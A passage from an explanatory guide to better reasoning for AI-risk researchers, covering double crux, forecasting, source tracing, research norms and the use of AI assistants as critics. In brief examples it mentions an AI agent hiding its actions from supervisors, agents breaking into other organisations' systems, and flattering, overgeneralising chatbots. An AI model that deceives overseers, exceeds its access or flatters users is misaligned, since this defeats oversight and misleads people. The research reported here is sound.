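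Many disagreements have no such central question. Suppose a person starts at even odds on a claim and has four separate reasons for it, each of which doubles the odds, giving 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If one reason turns out to be worthless, the odds fall to 8 to 1, or 89 percent, and the person hardly notices. When each person has something like eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, CFAR's own guide suggests saying so and carrying on as well as possible.

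The method also depends on what the two people know. A reader of Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux*, in the CFAR handbook version, described trying the method with other enthusiasts on whether a surgeon was operating correctly. None of them knew any medicine, and they searched their own beliefs for a testable question when they should have opened a textbook. Two AI researchers arguing about whether a pandemic could kill everyone are in much the same position until they consult an epidemiologist.

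Both people must assume that the other is arguing in good faith. Sabien defends this assumption with the example of a bag of marbles, 70 percent of which are black. Someone guessing the colour of each marble will be right 70 percent of the time by always saying black, but only 58 percent of the time by saying white for a random 30 percent of them. So if most people argue in good faith, assuming that everyone does leads to the fewest mistakes. But this argument applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and nothing distinguishes one marble from another. The second condition fails when, for example, someone has already misquoted an opponent three times, since that is evidence of bad faith.

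Sabien writes that the technique "has yet to receive formal study". Many people who attend the workshops say it helps, but they chose to attend and are judging their own progress. The closest test is the adversarial collaboration, where one of the best cruxes would have closed only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair. The conversations may still be useful, since two people can come to understand each other better without agreeing, but the result suggests that a researcher shouldn't expect one good question to settle an argument about extinction.

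### Writing down forecasts

Writing down a prediction keeps a researcher from misremembering it. The researcher chooses a question with a date, names the source that will settle it, writes down a probability and a reason, and scores the prediction when the answer arrives. This doesn't work for p(doom) itself, because nobody would be left to score the prediction if the answer were yes. A better question is whether a second AI company will report by 30 June 2027 that its agents have broken into another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The researcher should also write down in advance how a yes or a no would change their p(doom), which makes it harder to explain the result away.

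Among these methods, forecasting has the strongest evidence that it can be taught. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned some of them to about an hour of training in looking up how often similar events had happened before, averaging several estimates and watching for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than untrained forecasters' in each of the four years.

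The gain is real but modest. A 10 percent improvement would take a forecaster from a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18, roughly the difference between giving 55 percent and 58 percent to things that turned out to be true. The questions were mostly about geopolitics and mostly had answers within a year, and the volunteers enjoyed forecasting. Nobody has shown that the training improves forecasts of AI progress, and even experienced superforecasters badly underestimated that progress in the 2022 tournament.

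Keeping score can mislead people in other ways. Someone who correctly gives 95 percent to a series of events will average 0.0475, a much better score than the 0.25 they would average by correctly giving 50 percent to a series of coin flips. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions. Luck also affects scores for a long time. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 70 percent to each of 20 independent events, 14 will happen on average, but 11 or fewer will happen about one time in nine. A researcher who records three forecasts a month will need ten months to collect even 30, so at first the written reasons may teach more than the score.

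### Tracing a claim to its first source

Ten posts that repeat one argument can look like independent agreement. A researcher can check by tracing each post's links and citations back to their original sources and counting the distinct sources.

Tracing a claim to its original source can correct both how much evidence a reader thinks there is and what they think it shows. For example, a researcher might see six posts in a week about an AI agent that hid its actions from its supervisors. Two link to a news article, three quote the same thread on X, and one cites a research paper. The article and the thread turn out to describe that paper as well, so all six posts are about one experiment. According to the paper, the testers had also told the agent to reach its goal at any cost, which only one of the posts mentioned.

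Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied the counting error in an experiment, reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Participants estimated a number from the reports of four computers. In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was the average, 7.75. Some participants saw those four numbers. Others saw the first computer's 12 and three reports that each averaged the 12 with one of the other numbers, giving 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the originals with simple arithmetic, because if 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number, the other number must be 9. Averaging the reports directly gave 9.88, because it counted the 12 several times.

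Participants who saw the averaged reports tended to give the shared number too much weight, even though the instructions explained how the reports were made and the researchers paid for accuracy. Most people either corrected for the overlap fully or barely at all. Higher pay made them take longer but didn't help much. But when Enke and Zimmermann showed people both versions of the problem, the vast majority gave the right answer. People mostly had the skill to correct the error but didn't realize there was anything to correct. This suggests that simply asking "where did this come from?" before counting a post may help.

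Readers of real posts have a harder job because they aren't shown who copied whom. Sometimes the original evidence isn't public, as with METR's report on Anthropic. Readers can also conclude too much from finding a single source, since that source may be good. Even the correct method doesn't always give the closer estimate. In the first round of Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, the true number was 10, so the people who double-counted happened to be closer. The correct calculation would have beaten full double-counting in only six of the ten rounds, although it was the better method in all of them.

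### Rules for a group

The methods so far depend on individuals remembering to use them. A group can make some of them routine, for example by assigning one person to argue against a paper before it goes out. Navaie's July 2026 proposal for research norms in AI safety and alignment contains the most detailed set of such rules. Under these rules, researchers would normally try to break a result before anyone relied on it. Groups would also have to publish the critics' reports with the paper, have an outside team try to replicate any major safety claim, and appoint devil's advocates to argue against the group's view.

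The rules would become stricter as more depends on the claim. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label conjecture as conjecture, keep a list of unknowns and disclose conflicts of interest. Someone whose result will be used to justify releasing a model would have to follow every rule, unless a committee with an outside member agreed that publishing part of the evidence would be dangerous. A lottery would choose some of the more serious claims for independent checking, so that a laboratory couldn't offer only its safest work for inspection.

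Before announcing that its monitoring method catches deceptive agents, a safety team would have one member spend a week trying to prove that the method fails. The team would then send the result to someone from another community. An ethics researcher might ask which users the monitoring harms, and a sceptic like Narayanan might ask whether the deceptive agents resembled anything that people would build. The team would publish both the internal and outside reviews, even if it disagreed with them.

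Navaie calls the code "a well-specified proposal" and doesn't present it as validated. To test whether papers could be scored against the rules, he rated eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second person rated three of the papers, and the two agreed on 83 percent of the ratings. This was a small check of whether people can apply the scoring scheme, and it doesn't show that following the rules produces truer results. The write-up also describes scores for independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but its own table gives an average of about 0.6 and partial credit in three of the four groups.

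Another inconsistency, more important for blind spots, is that the list of principles and the scoring scheme define the eighth principle differently. The list calls it "epistemic hygiene" and includes the devil's advocate under it. The scoring scheme calls it "decision relevance", and a paper meets it by stating the limits of its claims and giving advice to decision-makers. A team could therefore earn full marks without appointing a devil's advocate.

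Research suggests that assigned critics are useful but a poor substitute for real opponents. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more originally when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone had been told to play devil's advocate. Colleagues may discount objections that they know the speaker doesn't hold, and an assigned critic may stop arguing after the first reasonable answer. A group in which everyone has the same p(doom) would do better to invite someone who disagrees than to assign a critic.

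Outside review has limits, because a team can choose a friendly reviewer and a company may restrict what its staff can tell reviewers. Navaie also expects that a laboratory that adopts the code when others do not will lose time to rivals, and hopes that conferences, funders or regulators will impose the same burden on everyone. A reading group or small academic team does not have this worry and could start right away.

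### AI systems as critics and summarisers

Researchers can test their views by arguing with an AI assistant. A researcher can open a new conversation, leave out their own opinion, and ask for the strongest case, with sources, that the chance of AI-caused extinction this century is below 1 percent. They can then argue back, ask for the opposite case in a separate conversation, and open at least two of the sources on each side. Many researchers would find this easier than asking a colleague, especially in a laboratory where one of the two positions is unpopular.

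There is good evidence that conversations with an AI model can change minds. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their specific points over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A fact-checker rated almost all of the 128 model claims they examined as true. The conversations may have worked so well because the model addressed each person's own evidence, and a researcher can copy this by typing in their actual reasons for a belief.

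Conspiracy theories are an unusually easy case, because there is plenty of evidence against most of them and an accurate model only has to present it. On existential risk, there is no settled answer for a model to move people towards. In a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, a model told to argue for conspiracy theories raised belief in them about as much as a model arguing against them lowered it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied political conversations between AI models and nearly 77,000 people, and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Feeling persuaded by a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it was right.

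An AI assistant can reinforce a researcher's blind spots by agreeing with whoever is asking. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, had more than 3,000 people discuss political issues with chatbots. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more extreme and more certain. Those who talked to a disagreeable one became less extreme and less certain, but they enjoyed it less and thought it was biased. A safety researcher who asks "Isn't it obvious that these companies are reckless?" may get a warm, well-written yes. A simple check is to ask the same question in two separate conversations, once as a believer and once as a sceptic, and compare the answers.

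It also matters which side a person argues. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, randomly assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on issues such as voting by post, either with a chatbot or in an essay. People who defended their own view while the chatbot argued against it moved further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view with the chatbot (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), and further than people who defended their own view in an essay.

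People who argued against their own view with the chatbot showed no measurable extra opinion change compared with people who wrote the same kind of essay alone, and they reported understanding the other side's perspective less well. Only 58 of the participants wrote essays, so these comparisons are rough. Zhu and colleagues found a small rise in perspective-taking two weeks later among those who had argued against themselves with the chatbot, but they hadn't planned that analysis. Together with the student experiment, this suggests that researchers should write the other side's case alone if they want to practise it, and let the AI argue it if they want to hear it.

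Researchers probably use AI more often to summarise than to argue, and AI summaries can make broader claims than the evidence supports. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries written by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models often turned limited findings into general ones, and the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to be accurate made overly broad claims more likely. For example, a model might report that the adversarial collaboration showed that experts don't change their minds about AI risk, when the study followed 22 selected people for eight weeks.

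Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may flatter and exaggerate less. But a user can't spot an error by reading a fluent summary alone, so the summary has to be checked against the paper. Comparing one sentence of each summary with the paper's abstract takes a minute and can show whether the summary misstates the number of people studied or the length of the study, or drops a cautious "may". Anthropic and OpenAI are also parties to the argument about AI risk. That doesn't make their assistants' answers wrong, but a researcher who asks only one company's assistant adds a source to the audit without much variety.

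### A routine for a busy researcher

The routine below takes about two and a half hours a month. The last column separates tested steps from those that are only plausible. Even for the tested steps, the evidence comes from other subjects or concerns other goals, so a researcher should treat every step as a self-experiment.

| Step | How often | Time | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether one would judge a surprising study the same way if its result were reversed | Whenever one comes up | 2 minutes | Mixed: it worked in 1984 and largely failed in the 2023 test |
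| Trace one much-repeated claim to its first source | Weekly | 15 minutes | Partly tested: drawing attention to overlap corrects double-counting in the laboratory |
| Count 20 items by community and replace one with a good item from a missing community | Monthly | 20 minutes | Only plausible |
| Record three dated forecasts and score any that are due | Monthly | 20 minutes | Tested: an hour of training improved geopolitical forecasts by 6 to 11 percent; not tested on AI |
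| Have an AI system argue against one's own view, and open two of its sources | Monthly | 15 minutes | Tested for changing minds, not for making them more accurate |
| Write one page for the other side and show it to someone who holds that view | Every three months | 1 hour | Tested for changing positions, not for making them more accurate |
| Look for a double crux with someone who disagrees | Every three months | 1 hour | Only plausible |
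| Ask a real opponent to review an important claim before publishing it | Before each major paper | Varies | Sincere dissent has some support; the full set of rules is untested |

Someone with only half an hour a month should first follow the Good Judgment Project's advice to look up, before writing each forecast, how often similar things have happened, and then spend the remaining time tracing a claim. The audit is worth doing once, even without evidence that it helps, because it takes 20 minutes and shows whether one's reading list leaves out a community entirely.
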